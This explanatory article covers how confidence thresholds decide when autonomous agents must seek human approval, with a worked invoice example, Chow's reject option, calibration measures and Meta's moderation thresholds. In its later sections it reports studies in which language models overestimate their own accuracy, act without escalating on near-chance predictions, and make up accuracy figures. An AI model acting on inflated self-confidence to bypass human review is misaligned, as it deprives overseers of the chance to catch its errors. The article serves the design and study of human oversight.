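# Confidence thresholds for human approval in autonomous systems, and when approval counts as oversight

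## How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a rule that holds an autonomous system's proposed action until a person approves or rejects it. Coding assistants, payment software and other systems that do most of their work unattended can have such gates. Many of these systems estimate how likely a proposed action is to be right, act alone if the estimate is above a threshold, and refer the action to a person if it is below. This is meant to focus people's attention on the actions most likely to be wrong.

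Roboticists broadly call a machine autonomous if it can work for a long period without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to software. It defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. The agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to run without the user's involvement. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on the word "agent", but most uses imply some independent planning and action over several steps.

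### One payment, start to finish

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay invoices. The agent proposes 1,000 payments a day, and 50 of them are wrong, such as duplicates or payments for goods that never arrived. A wrong payment costs the company $50 on average. A clerk takes three minutes to review a payment, which costs $2.

A packaging supplier sends an invoice for $1,840. The agent checks it against the purchase order, finds a $40 freight charge that isn't on the order, and proposes to pay the full amount anyway. It attaches a confidence score of 0.91, the system's estimate of the probability that the proposed action is right. The company has set its confidence threshold, the score below which the system needs approval to act, at 0.96, which it calculated from the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake. Because the score is below the threshold, the software holds the payment and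 places an approval request in the clerk's queue.

The clerk reviewing the payment opens the request, looks up the supplier's terms, sees that freight is extra, and approves. The money leaves the bank only after she approves. If she had rejected the payment, her reason could have gone back to the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a practical handbook, describes systems that add a person's corrections to the material the model is working from, so that it can change its plan. It also describes agents that pause, email someone, and resume when the approval arrives, which matters if the clerk doesn't get to her queue until the afternoon.

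Comparing a score with a threshold makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. If they are, nine in ten payments scored 0.9 are right.

Even a well-calibrated score leaves the gate open to two errors. A false alarm is a request about an action that was right all along, like the packaging invoice. A miss is a wrong action that scores above the threshold and goes through with nobody looking. Moving the threshold trades one for the other, and the extremes are easy to work out for the invoice agent. If it asks about everything, there are no misses, but the clerks face 950 false alarms a day and spend 50 hours and $2,000 on reviews. If it never asks, the reviews cost nothing and the 50 misses cost $2,500. (A clerk who waves through a wrong payment is a separate problem. The gate did its part there, and the person didn't.)

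### Three reasons to ask

Some kinds of action need approval however high the confidence score, because a mistake would be large or permanent. IMDA's examples are deleting a database and making a payment above a predefined amount. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent that browses the web and handles files for a user, has a broader test that requires approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful. Under this test, typing sensitive information into a website needs approval, but an ordinary search query doesn't.

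Any program can check whether a payment exceeds $10,000, but deciding whether an action is "potentially harmful" takes judgment. In *Magentic-UI*, a language model makes that decision. It reads the proposed action and its history and answers yes or no, with an instruction to require approval when unsure. So a rule about kinds of action can still depend on a model's uncertainty.

Rules can also make human review the default. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person, whereas under a bare confidence threshold it would go ahead if its score happened to be high. The rules need upkeep, however. If the categories are too coarse, they block safe actions, and if they are too fine,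 they become a burden to maintain.

Authorization is a separate matter. It means the user has permitted a particular action, whether or not the action would succeed. If the finance director has frozen all payments to a supplier during a dispute, an invoice from that supplier may be genuine, correct to the cent and scored 0.99, but the agent still isn't authorized to pay it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, makes a related distinction between the risk that a model misreads what the user wants, or follows malicious instructions from a third party, and the risk that it understands the task but makes mistakes in carrying it out (OpenAI, 2025). The remedies for misreading include asking clarifying questions, while those for mistakes in execution include limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty.

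A score that counts a payment as "right" only if it is both correct and allowed doesn't show who should review it. The clerk can check a freight charge, but only the finance director can lift the freeze, and a score of 0.6 could reflect doubt about either.

Not every question an agent asks a person is a request for approval. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for building personal agents, separates permission requests from questions the agent asks the user because it lacks information. Both pause the work until the user answers. But if the agent can't tell which of two departments ordered the boxes, it needs the clerk to name the department, and a "yes" doesn't help.

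Practical guides join the triggers with "or". Roitman's rule has the agent escalate, meaning hand the decision to a person, under this condition:

*p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or cost > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability of success, *τ* is the confidence threshold, and *B* is the amount the agent may spend on its own. The formula omits permission, but Roitman's reasons to escalate include tasks outside the agent's defined scope, which is nearly the same condition. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, lists similar signals for escalation: sensitive data, irreversible operations, and confidence below a threshold.

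With "or", a single condition is enough, and a high score can't buy an exemption from the other two. Applied to the invoice company, with a spending limit of $10,000, the combined rule sorts four payments like this:

| Payment | Score | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| $1,840 to the packaging supplier | 0.91 | Asks: the score is below 0.96 |
| $64,000 to a machine maker | 0.99 | Asks: the amount is over the limit |
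| $700 to the supplier in dispute | 0.99 | Asks: it has no permission |
| $310 to the electricity company | 0.98 | Pays |

The company had to depart slightly from the rule to get this result. Roitman counts purchases as irreversible, along with sent emails and deleted files, and a bank transfer is also hard to reverse. Read literally, the irreversibility condition would require approval for all 1,000 payments, regardless of score. The company used its spending limit in place of that condition, which amounts to accepting small permanent mistakes.

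*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts current agents by what makes them stop for approval. Judging by its classification, confidence seems not to be the most common trigger in products. Some agents, including the coding agent Claude Code and the restricted mode of Google's Gemini CLI, ask before every action by default. Others, such as the code editor Cursor, estimate how risky an action is and ask when the risk exceeds a threshold. Risk is different from confidence, since an action can be very likely to succeed and still be dangerous. Several let users write their own rules about which actions to allow, deny or ask about. The paper gives Microsoft Agent Framework as its example of escalation when the agent's own confidence falls too low.

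### Before, during or after the action

So far, the person has always reviewed the action before it happens. The review can also take place during the action or after it. A company can let payments go ahead while someone watches and can interrupt them, perhaps by showing each transfer on a screen for ten minutes before the money leaves. Or it can let the agent pay and have a clerk go through the payments the next day.

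When the clerk is at lunch, payments that need her approval wait, while payments she only monitors go through unwatched. If she reviews payments afterwards, they go through whether or not she is there, but her absence delays the discovery of a bad one, and by then the company has to ask for its money back. Review after the fact works better when an agent can carry out a step without committing it. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that show a person the result of a step before committing it, which suits a draft or a code change much better than a bank transfer.

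Engineers often describe a human who approves actions in advance as "in the loop" and one who monitors them as "on the loop". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses both terms, along with "out of the loop" for an agent that acts alone apart from occasional guidance. The paper examines a public collection of agent loops, which are written specifications that let an agent keep working without step-by-step prompts. Human approval appears in 36 percent of them, concentrated where actions are destructive, financial or external, or affect a live system, where errors tend to be hard to reverse. The paper recommends requiring approval for such actions, citing an earlier finding that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily.

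### Levels of automation and autonomy

Engineers were ranking such arrangements long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person and a computer could share control of a remote underwater vehicle, and their work led to a scale of ten levels of automation. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a simplified version, which runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts and ignores the human. Levels 4 to 7 are the ones that matter for approval gates. At level 4 the computer suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. According to Inagaki, the human has the final say up to level 5, but this is not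 guaranteed from level 6 upwards.

The invoice agent doesn't fit on any one level. It handles the packaging invoice at level 5 and the electricity bill at level 7 or higher, depending on whether anyone hears about the payment afterwards. The threshold determines which side of Inagaki's line each payment falls on. Inagaki calls this general kind of arrangement adaptive automation, in which control shifts between human and machine during operation according to set criteria. The chapter calls the question of who decides on the shift one of the most crucial in the field.

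There are good arguments for sometimes leaving that decision to the machine. When an engine fails during takeoff, the pilots have a second or two to recognize the alert, judge the situation and, if they decide to stop, start braking. Some combat aircraft carry a system that warns of a collision with the ground and takes over the controls if the pilot doesn't respond. An overloaded person may have no attention left even to call for help. These arguments don't apply very well to invoices, which can nearly always wait an hour. The volume of reviews, at three minutes each, pushes a company to let the agent decide.

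Feng and colleagues propose a newer scale for AI agents, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and press an emergency stop. The approval gate belongs at level 4, where the agent plans and works by itself and involves the user only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve or needs approval for a consequential action. They argue that the level is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step.

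A confidence threshold makes that decision adjustable. A threshold near 1 sends nearly every payment to the clerk. This is close to the arrangement with the most human involvement of the four that IMDA adapted from this scale, in which a person reviews and approves every action. A threshold of 0 sends no payments to the clerk, who becomes an observer. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe autonomy as a setting in the software around the model that an organization can adjust for each task or tool.

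The company set the threshold at 0.96 and can change it at any time, but the agent produces the scores. In some designs, the agent also compares them with the threshold. A sample set of instructions in Roitman's handbook tells the model to escalate to a human if its confidence is below the threshold, so the model both produces the score and acts on it. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. The clerk can refuse any payment that reaches her queue, but a wrong payment that scores 0.97 will go through without her seeing it unless another check stops it.

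## How the threshold level is chosen

The invoice company's threshold of 0.96 follows from the cost of a review, $2, and the average cost of a mistake, $50. This assumes for now that the clerk who reviews a payment always judges it correctly.

Take a payment with confidence score *p*. If the agent pays without asking, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the payment is wrong, so acting costs the company (1 − *p*) × $50 on average. If the agent asks, the company spends $2 whatever the score is, and the clerk catches any mistake. Asking is cheaper when

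$2 < (1 − *p*) × $50

Dividing both sides by $50 gives 1 − *p* > 0.04, or *p* < 0.96. With *c* for the cost of a review and *L* for the loss from a mistake, the agent should ask when

*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

The packaging invoice scored 0.91, so it had a 9 percent chance of being wrong. Paying it without review would have cost $4.50 on average, more than the $2 cost of a review. The electricity bill, at 0.98, had an expected loss of $1, so a review would have cost more than it saved.

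Only the ratio of the two costs matters. A mistake costs as much as 25 reviews, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 25. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimizes expected cost, provided the scores are perfectly calibrated. (They also found that language models left to decide for themselves escalate at very different levels of accuracy.)

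The formula can also show what a given threshold assumes about mistakes. A threshold of 0.90 makes sense if a mistake is ten times as bad as having to do a review, and 0.99 if it is a hundred times as bad. A manager who picks 0.90 because it sounds cautious has assumed the first ratio, perhaps without knowing it.

### The reject option

The engineer C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and analyzed it further in a 1970 paper that Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). A machine that can't tell a 3 from an 8 may decline to choose and pass the character on, for example to a person. Engineers call this the reject option. Chow's rule is to reject when the probability of the most likely answer is below 1 − *t*, where *t* is how bad a rejection is on a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for an error. For the invoice agent,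 *t* is 2/50, or 0.04.

Chow proved that *t* is also an upper bound on the error rate. If the scores are calibrated, on average no more than 4 percent of the payments that go through without human approval will be wrong. The share will usually be far lower, because many of these payments will score well above 0.96.

Chow also showed that *t* is the rate at which errors fall as rejections increase. If the company raises its threshold slightly, the extra payments sent to the clerk all score about 0.96, so she reviews 100 of them to find four mistakes. At a threshold of 0.99, she would review 100 to find one. The higher the threshold already is, the more extra reviews it takes to find each additional mistake.

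*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) measured the trade-off between refusals and wrong answers in language models. Eleven models answered 817 multiple-choice questions designed to catch common misconceptions, and could decline to answer if their confidence in the information they needed was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increased the share of questions they declined from 6.2 to 12.3 percent and cut wrong answers from 10.5 to 8.9 percent of all questions, which is nearly four extra refusals for each wrong answer avoided. If every refusal goes to a person who answers correctly, the higher threshold is better when one wrong answer is worse than about four referrals.

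These scores don't behave like probabilities. If they did, between 10 and 20 percent of the questions scored between 0.80 and 0.90 would have been answered wrong, but the change in wrong answers suggests that about 26 percent were. Şenol therefore treats the threshold as a setting to tune by experiment. A company with uncalibrated scores can do the same, choosing its threshold from the measured tradeoff between requests and mistakes instead of the formula.

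The invoice agent might also need more than one threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the agent is overconfident about new suppliers but accurate about utility bills, invoices from new suppliers should have a higher threshold.

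### Doing nothing is a third option

An agent can also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This usually produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

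The same calculation applies to invoices. If refusing a genuine invoice costs the company $10 in late fees and phone calls, refusing an invoice with score *p* costs *p* × $10 on average, which is less than a $2 review if *p* is below 0.20. So the agent should refuse invoices that score under 0.20, ask the clerk about those between 0.20 and 0.96, and pay the rest. Without the lower threshold, the clerk would spend time rejecting invoices that are almost certainly fake.

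In Horvitz's design, the thresholds could change with the situation. When the user is concentrating on another task, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying, so the program should be more certain before opening one. When the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help is worse, so the threshold for acting is lower. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

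The invoice company's $50 loss is an average, so the company can adjust the threshold to the possible loss on each payment. The doubt about the packaging invoice concerned a $40 freight charge, so the right threshold for that payment was 1 − 2/40, or 0.95. With a confidence of 0.91, the payment would still have gone to the clerk.

### When the reviewer misses mistakes

Real reviewers approve some of the wrong payments they see. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of wrong payments shown to the clerk that she rejects. Asking now costs the review plus the mistakes she lets through:

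*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*

Acting still costs (1 − *p*)*L*. Subtracting the missed mistakes from both sides leaves *c* < (1 − *p*)*dL*, so the agent should ask when

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*dL*)

If the clerk catches 40 percent of wrong payments, a review of a wrong payment saves $20 on average instead of $50, and the threshold falls to 1 − 2/20, or 0.90. It falls for larger and smaller losses too:

| Loss from a mistake | Threshold if the clerk catches every mistake | Threshold if she catches 40 percent |
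|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0.50 | Never ask |
| $50 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| $500 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| $10,000 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 |

The clerk may also reject correct payments. If she rejects a share *f* of them, and each mistake costs *K*, the threshold becomes (*dL* − *c*)/(*dL* + *fK*). With *f* at 5 percent and *K* at $10, it drops from 0.90 to about 0.88.

When reviewers catch fewer mistakes, it can make sense to send them fewer payments. Suppose 100 payments all score 0.93 and seven are wrong. Paying them all without review costs $350, or $50 per mistake. If a clerk reviews them and catches every mistake, the only cost is $200 for her time. If she catches only 40 percent, she misses 4.2 mistakes on average, which adds $210 and brings the total to $410. The company would then save $60 by paying without review.

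But at the lower threshold, all seven wrong payments go through instead of 4.2. This saves money by accepting more mistakes, so it doesn't show that the system has become safer. The formula also treats the clerk's catch rate as fixed, though the company may be able to improve it. A reviewer who caught every mistake would be worth up to $3.50 per payment here. If the mistakes were wrong drug doses and pharmacists caught 40 percent of them, few people would want the hospital to respond by having pharmacists check fewer prescriptions.

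Once the catch rate falls to 4 percent, a review saves no more than the $2 it costs, so the formula sets the threshold at zero. The company's own cost calculation would then justify running the process with no human check.

If the clerk pays less attention as her queue grows, her catch rate depends on the threshold, and the company has to solve for both together.

### Why a threshold of 0.9998 is hard to check

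For a mistake that would cost $10,000, the formula with a perfect reviewer gives a threshold of 0.9998, so the agent would pay without asking only if the chance of a mistake was below one in 5,000. It takes a great deal of evidence to know that payments with such scores are right that often.

Suppose the company checks *n* of these payments and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.0002, the probability of that result would be 0.9998 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 15,000. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation: after *n* independent cases without an error, one can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. A threshold of 0.96, which allows an error rate of 0.04, needs only about 75 error-free cases.

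Checking 15,000 payments at three minutes and $2 each would take 750 hours and cost $30,000, as much as three of the mistakes the company wants to prevent. A single mistake in the sample would raise the number of payments to check to nearly 24,000. These figures assume the checker misses nothing. If the checker catches only 40 percent of mistakes, the company would need to check 37,500 payments and find no mistakes.

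The payments also have to resemble the ones the agent will handle later, and a company that makes 1,000 payments a day won't see many that could lose it $10,000. This is a good reason to have a spending limit, because a rule that sends every payment above $10,000 to a person doesn't depend on anyone being able to tell 0.9998 from 0.999.

### Fixing the error rate

The cost rule requires putting a number on how bad a mistake is, which may be hard to agree on. An alternative is to choose an acceptable error rate for automatic decisions and find a threshold that meets it on test data.

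Liu and Du (2026) used this method in *LoMASA* for an assistant that helps salespeople quote prices to business customers. After each change to a quote, the assistant decides whether to commit to the price and whether to involve a manager. Using simulated negotiations, they looked for the lowest threshold at which no more than 10 percent of accepted decisions were wrong. The threshold was 0.739 for committing and 0.619 for involving a manager. A second, slower model, consulted when the first was unsure, needed a threshold of 0.997. The thresholds differed widely despite the shared error limit because the same score meant different things depending on the model and the question.

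They then ran the assistant on 1,512 new decisions. Fixed pricing rules sent 42.5 percent to the manager, 19.5 percent went to the salesperson, and the assistant settled the remaining 38 percent alone. In the decisions it settled alone, 10.6 percent of its choices about whether to commit were wrong. That is only slightly above the target, but a threshold that meets a target on one sample can miss it on the next.

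An average can also hide very doubtful individual decisions. If the scores are calibrated, a decision scored 0.74 has a 26 percent chance of being wrong, but it is accepted because the many safer decisions bring the average down. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.74 would be right only if a mistake cost less than four times as much as a review. An error rate also doesn't distinguish cheap mistakes from expensive ones. The test included 49 quotes that no fixed rule covered and that later turned out to be badly underpriced. The assistant let 15 of them through without alerting anyone.

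The number of the invoice agent's payments that need review depends heavily on the error rate someone chooses to tolerate. The agent is wrong about 5 percent of payments, so a tolerance of 5 percent would require no reviews.

Conformal prediction can set such a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. KnowNo, a 2023 robot planner, used it to decide when to ask for help. A language model scores several possible next steps, and the planner keeps those that score above a cutoff. If exactly one step is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

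In the example of the invoice agent that can't tell which department ordered some boxes, the company sets the cutoff using 99 past invoices for which it knows the right department. It sorts the scores the agent gave to the right departments and uses the tenth lowest as the cutoff. If a new invoice comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its right department is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score has a 10 percent chance of landing in the bottom ten, below the cutoff, so the right department stays on the list at least 90 percent of the time.

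Suppose the cutoff is 0.20, and for the new invoice the agent scores the warehouse at 0.55, the shop at 0.38 and the office at 0.07. Two departments score above the cutoff and stay on the list, so the agent asks. Badly calibrated scores make the lists longer and the questions more frequent, but the guarantee still holds, and the right answer is on the list just as often.

The guarantee covers all invoices together, including those the agent asks about. If the agent acts alone on half of them, up to 20 percent of those could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. It is also an average over kinds of invoice, so the agent could do well on familiar suppliers and badly on new ones. It no longer holds if the mix of invoices changes, for example when the company opens a branch abroad. It also does not cover whether the person who gets the question will answer it correctly.

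### Fixing the number of requests

A company can also base the threshold on how many requests its staff can review. If two clerks each have five hours a day for reviews, and each review takes three minutes, they can handle 200 requests. The agent ranks the day's payments by confidence score and sends the clerks the lowest 200. The threshold is the highest score among those 200, which might be 0.94 on Monday and 0.97 on Tuesday.

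This method protects the clerks' time, and its scores must rank payments correctly but need not be calibrated. It doesn't limit mistakes. If the 200th payment scores 0.90, the next one has roughly a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so skipping its review saves $2 but adds about $5 in expected losses. With a perfect reviewer and calibrated scores, another hour of clerk time would cost $40 and prevent up to about $100 in losses. The company can therefore use the cutoff to decide whether it has enough clerks.

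The methods differ most when many inputs go wrong at once. Suppose a supplier's new software garbles 400 invoices and the agent correctly gives them low scores. The cost rule sends all 400 to the clerks, who may be unable to keep up. With a fixed number of requests, the clerks get their usual 200, and at least half of the garbled invoices are paid unseen. A threshold fitted to a tolerated error rate also sends the low-scoring invoices to the clerks. If the agent fails to notice the garbling and scores the invoices highly, the cost rule fails, and so does the fitted threshold, because the error rate on the old test data is no longer a reliable guide.

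Review capacity can also determine who gets human review. After the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta removed videos that showed identifiable hostages at the moment of their kidnapping. Families then began sharing the videos to raise awareness, and Meta decided to allow them with a warning screen. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, describes the rollout in its ruling *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. From about October 20, the exception applied only to accounts in a program that guarantees extra human review, partly because Meta was unsure how much review capacity it had. It did not apply to other users until November 16. The Board concluded that Meta should have moved faster.

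### Meta's thresholds

Meta also changed its confidence thresholds during the same crisis. Its software scores how likely a post is to break a rule and automatically removes the post if the score is high enough. As with the invoice agent, a lower threshold means the software acts more often without a person. But here the action is removing a post, and a mistake usually harms the person who wrote it.

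According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta lowered its threshold for removing violent and graphic content in response to a surge of such posts after October 7. It also lowered its thresholds for hate speech, incitement and bullying. The changes applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta meant them to be temporary but had not reversed them by December 11. The Oversight Board said that with lower thresholds Meta would miss fewer posts that broke the rules, including where it had too few human reviewers, but would remove more posts that didn't.

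The Board's rulings don't give the thresholds. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reported that Meta lowered its threshold for offensive content from 80 percent to 40 percent in response to a five- to tenfold rise in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories according to a Meta manager, and that the company turned up its filters again for the Palestinian territories only. Employees objected on an internal forum that this contradicted Meta's public promise to apply its rules equally around the world.

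If the reported figures are right, they imply that Meta came to give wrongful removals much less weight relative to leaving up posts that break the rules. Suppose the only choices are to remove a post or leave it up, and the score is a calibrated probability that the post breaks the rules. A removal threshold of 80 percent is then appropriate if a wrongful removal is as bad as leaving up four posts that break the rules. A threshold of 40 percent is appropriate if a wrongful removal is only two-thirds as bad as leaving up one, so the relative weight on wrongful removals would have fallen by a factor of six.

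Part of the change may have been a correction to the scores, because a post that scores 40 percent may be more likely to break the rules when violent posts surge than in a normal week. Meta also withheld some of the penalties that normally follow a removal, so a mistaken removal did less harm to the user. The Oversight Board accepted that this helped but found it insufficient to protect people who were documenting possible abuses.

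In the case that gave the ruling its name, an Instagram user posted a video in November 2023 of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal based on a high score. No person reviewed the video at either stage. After the Board selected the case, Meta concluded that it should have left the post up. The Board said the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal. However, the high score at the appeal suggests that a higher threshold might not have prevented it.

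The number of people in that position is harder to estimate. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a report on Meta's treatment of posts supporting Palestinians, reviewed 1,050 cases of what it called online censorship from more than 60 countries, but cautioned that they were not necessarily representative. PBS reported in *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* that daily appeals to the Board about the Middle East and North Africa nearly tripled in the weeks after the attack. People were also posting much more about the region, so appeals could have risen even if the error rate had not changed.

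In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a move the other way. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him as saying that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before removing content. He called this a trade-off because Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer posts by innocent people. Meta would also wait for someone to report less serious violations instead of searching for them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta would more often require several reviewers to agree before removing a post.

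According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts and other items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Several changes happened at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the threshold alone. Fewer removals would also mean fewer wrongful removals, even if the software were no more accurate.

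Both decisions reduced harm to one group by increasing harm to another. A low threshold hurts people whose legitimate posts are removed and the audience that would have seen them, while a high threshold hurts people who face harassment or threats that the software could have removed. Meta chose how to balance these harms in 2023 and again in 2025, but users bore most of them.

The invoice company's $50 figure has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It includes the company's losses but not the harm to a small supplier who can't pay wages because a genuine invoice is stuck in a queue. The finance director could include that harm, but the formula doesn't require it, and the supplier has no say in the threshold.

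Without data, outsiders can't check the choice of threshold. The Oversight Board urged Meta to disclose how many posts it removes automatically under each policy and what share of those removals it reverses after human review.

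## Whether a system's confidence is accurate enough to gate its actions

The confidence scores behind a threshold must be calibrated, and they must also discriminate, which means that wrong actions get lower scores than right ones. A system's scores can have either property without the other.

Suppose the invoice agent scores each of its 1,000 daily payments at 0.95, and 950 of them are right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help choose which payments to review. A threshold of 0.96 sends all 1,000 to the clerk, and a threshold of 0.94 sends none. A second agent scores the 950 right payments at 0.99 and the 50 wrong ones at 0.98. It is badly calibrated, because payments scored 0.98 are never right, and at a threshold of 0.96 every mistake goes through. But a threshold of 0.985 sends the clerk exactly the 50 wrong payments.

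The second agent is much easier to fix. With enough past results, the company can recalibrate it by replacing each score with how often past payments with that score turned out to be right. Recalibration doesn't help the first agent, because its scores don't put the payments in any order.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, so the two agents are at opposite ends of that range. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the ranking, so inflating all the scores equally leaves it unchanged.

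Expected calibration error measures how closely a system's confidence scores match how often it is right. Actions are grouped by score, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean score and the share of its actions that were right, weighted by group size. If 800 payments score 0.99 and 98 percent of them are right, while 200 score 0.90 and 83 percent are right, the error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.07, or 0.022.

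The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It depends on both properties, and lower is better. By this measure the two invoice agents are almost equally good, at 0.0475 and 0.0481, although one is useless for a gate and the other needs only a different threshold.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. If the agent has to answer "pay" or "hold" in a single token, the probability of "pay" can serve as its score. The sales assistant that Liu and Du tested got its scores this way, with a calibration error of 0.016. When the same model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the error was 0.125. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities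 in models trained to follow instructions. Token probabilities are also often unavailable for commercial models, and a payment that takes thirty steps has no single token that represents its success.

The confidence levels that models state tend to bunch together. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models arithmetic problems with a mistake planted in an earlier step. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both. In Şenol's test of eleven models, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 increased the share of questions the models declined only from 5.4 to 6.2 percent. A manager who made that change would wrongly think the system had become much more cautious.

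Goel and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. It detected the planted mistake almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Models sometimes recover from a bad step, so detecting a mistake isn't enough to estimate the probability of failure.

A third method is to run the agent several times and count how often it gives the same answer. If nine runs out of ten pick the warehouse as the department that ordered the boxes, the score is 0.9. This takes ten runs, and it fails when the agent makes the same mistake every time. For example, an agent that always swaps the day and month when reading a supplier's dates will give the same wrong date in all ten runs and score 1.0.

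The company can also use a separate model to produce the score. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that bases the score on an agent's entire run, including how its uncertainty changes from step to step, instead of only the final output. A separate model can be too lenient, however. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), judge models wrongly passed 13 percent of failed attempts at telecom customer service tasks and 53 percent of those at retail ones.

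### When models decide for themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied models that both judge their own reliability and decide whether to escalate. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. Most are small or have since been superseded. The main tasks came from records of human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

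Each test had two turns. The model made a prediction in the first, then saw that prediction in the second and chose to act on it or escalate to a human. Most prompts included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case, for example that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. Varying this figure showed how often each model escalated at different levels of accuracy.

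A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, estimated by fitting a line to the results. For GPT-5-mini it was 53 percent, so the model tended to act even when its predictions were barely better than a coin flip. For the smaller GPT-5-nano it was 91 percent. For two models it was above 100 percent, so the fitted line predicted escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

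The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalates 30 percent of loan cases without the figure, and also escalated 30 percent when the figure was 85 percent, its implied estimate is 85 percent. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type.

GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, since its estimated accuracy was 80 percent and its actual accuracy was 78 percent. But its errors on individual types of case ranged from a 38-point underestimate on loans to a 27-point overestimate on toxic comments, and they nearly canceled out in the average. A company that checked only the average would approve a gate that sends too many easy loan decisions to human reviewers and lets bad decisions about comments through without review.

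In the next test, two models were told that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75 percent confidence the right threshold for acting. The table shows how often their choices matched this threshold.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, computing the expected loss from acting, and comparing it with the loss from escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even about films, which the training had left out.

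When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84 percent. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent.

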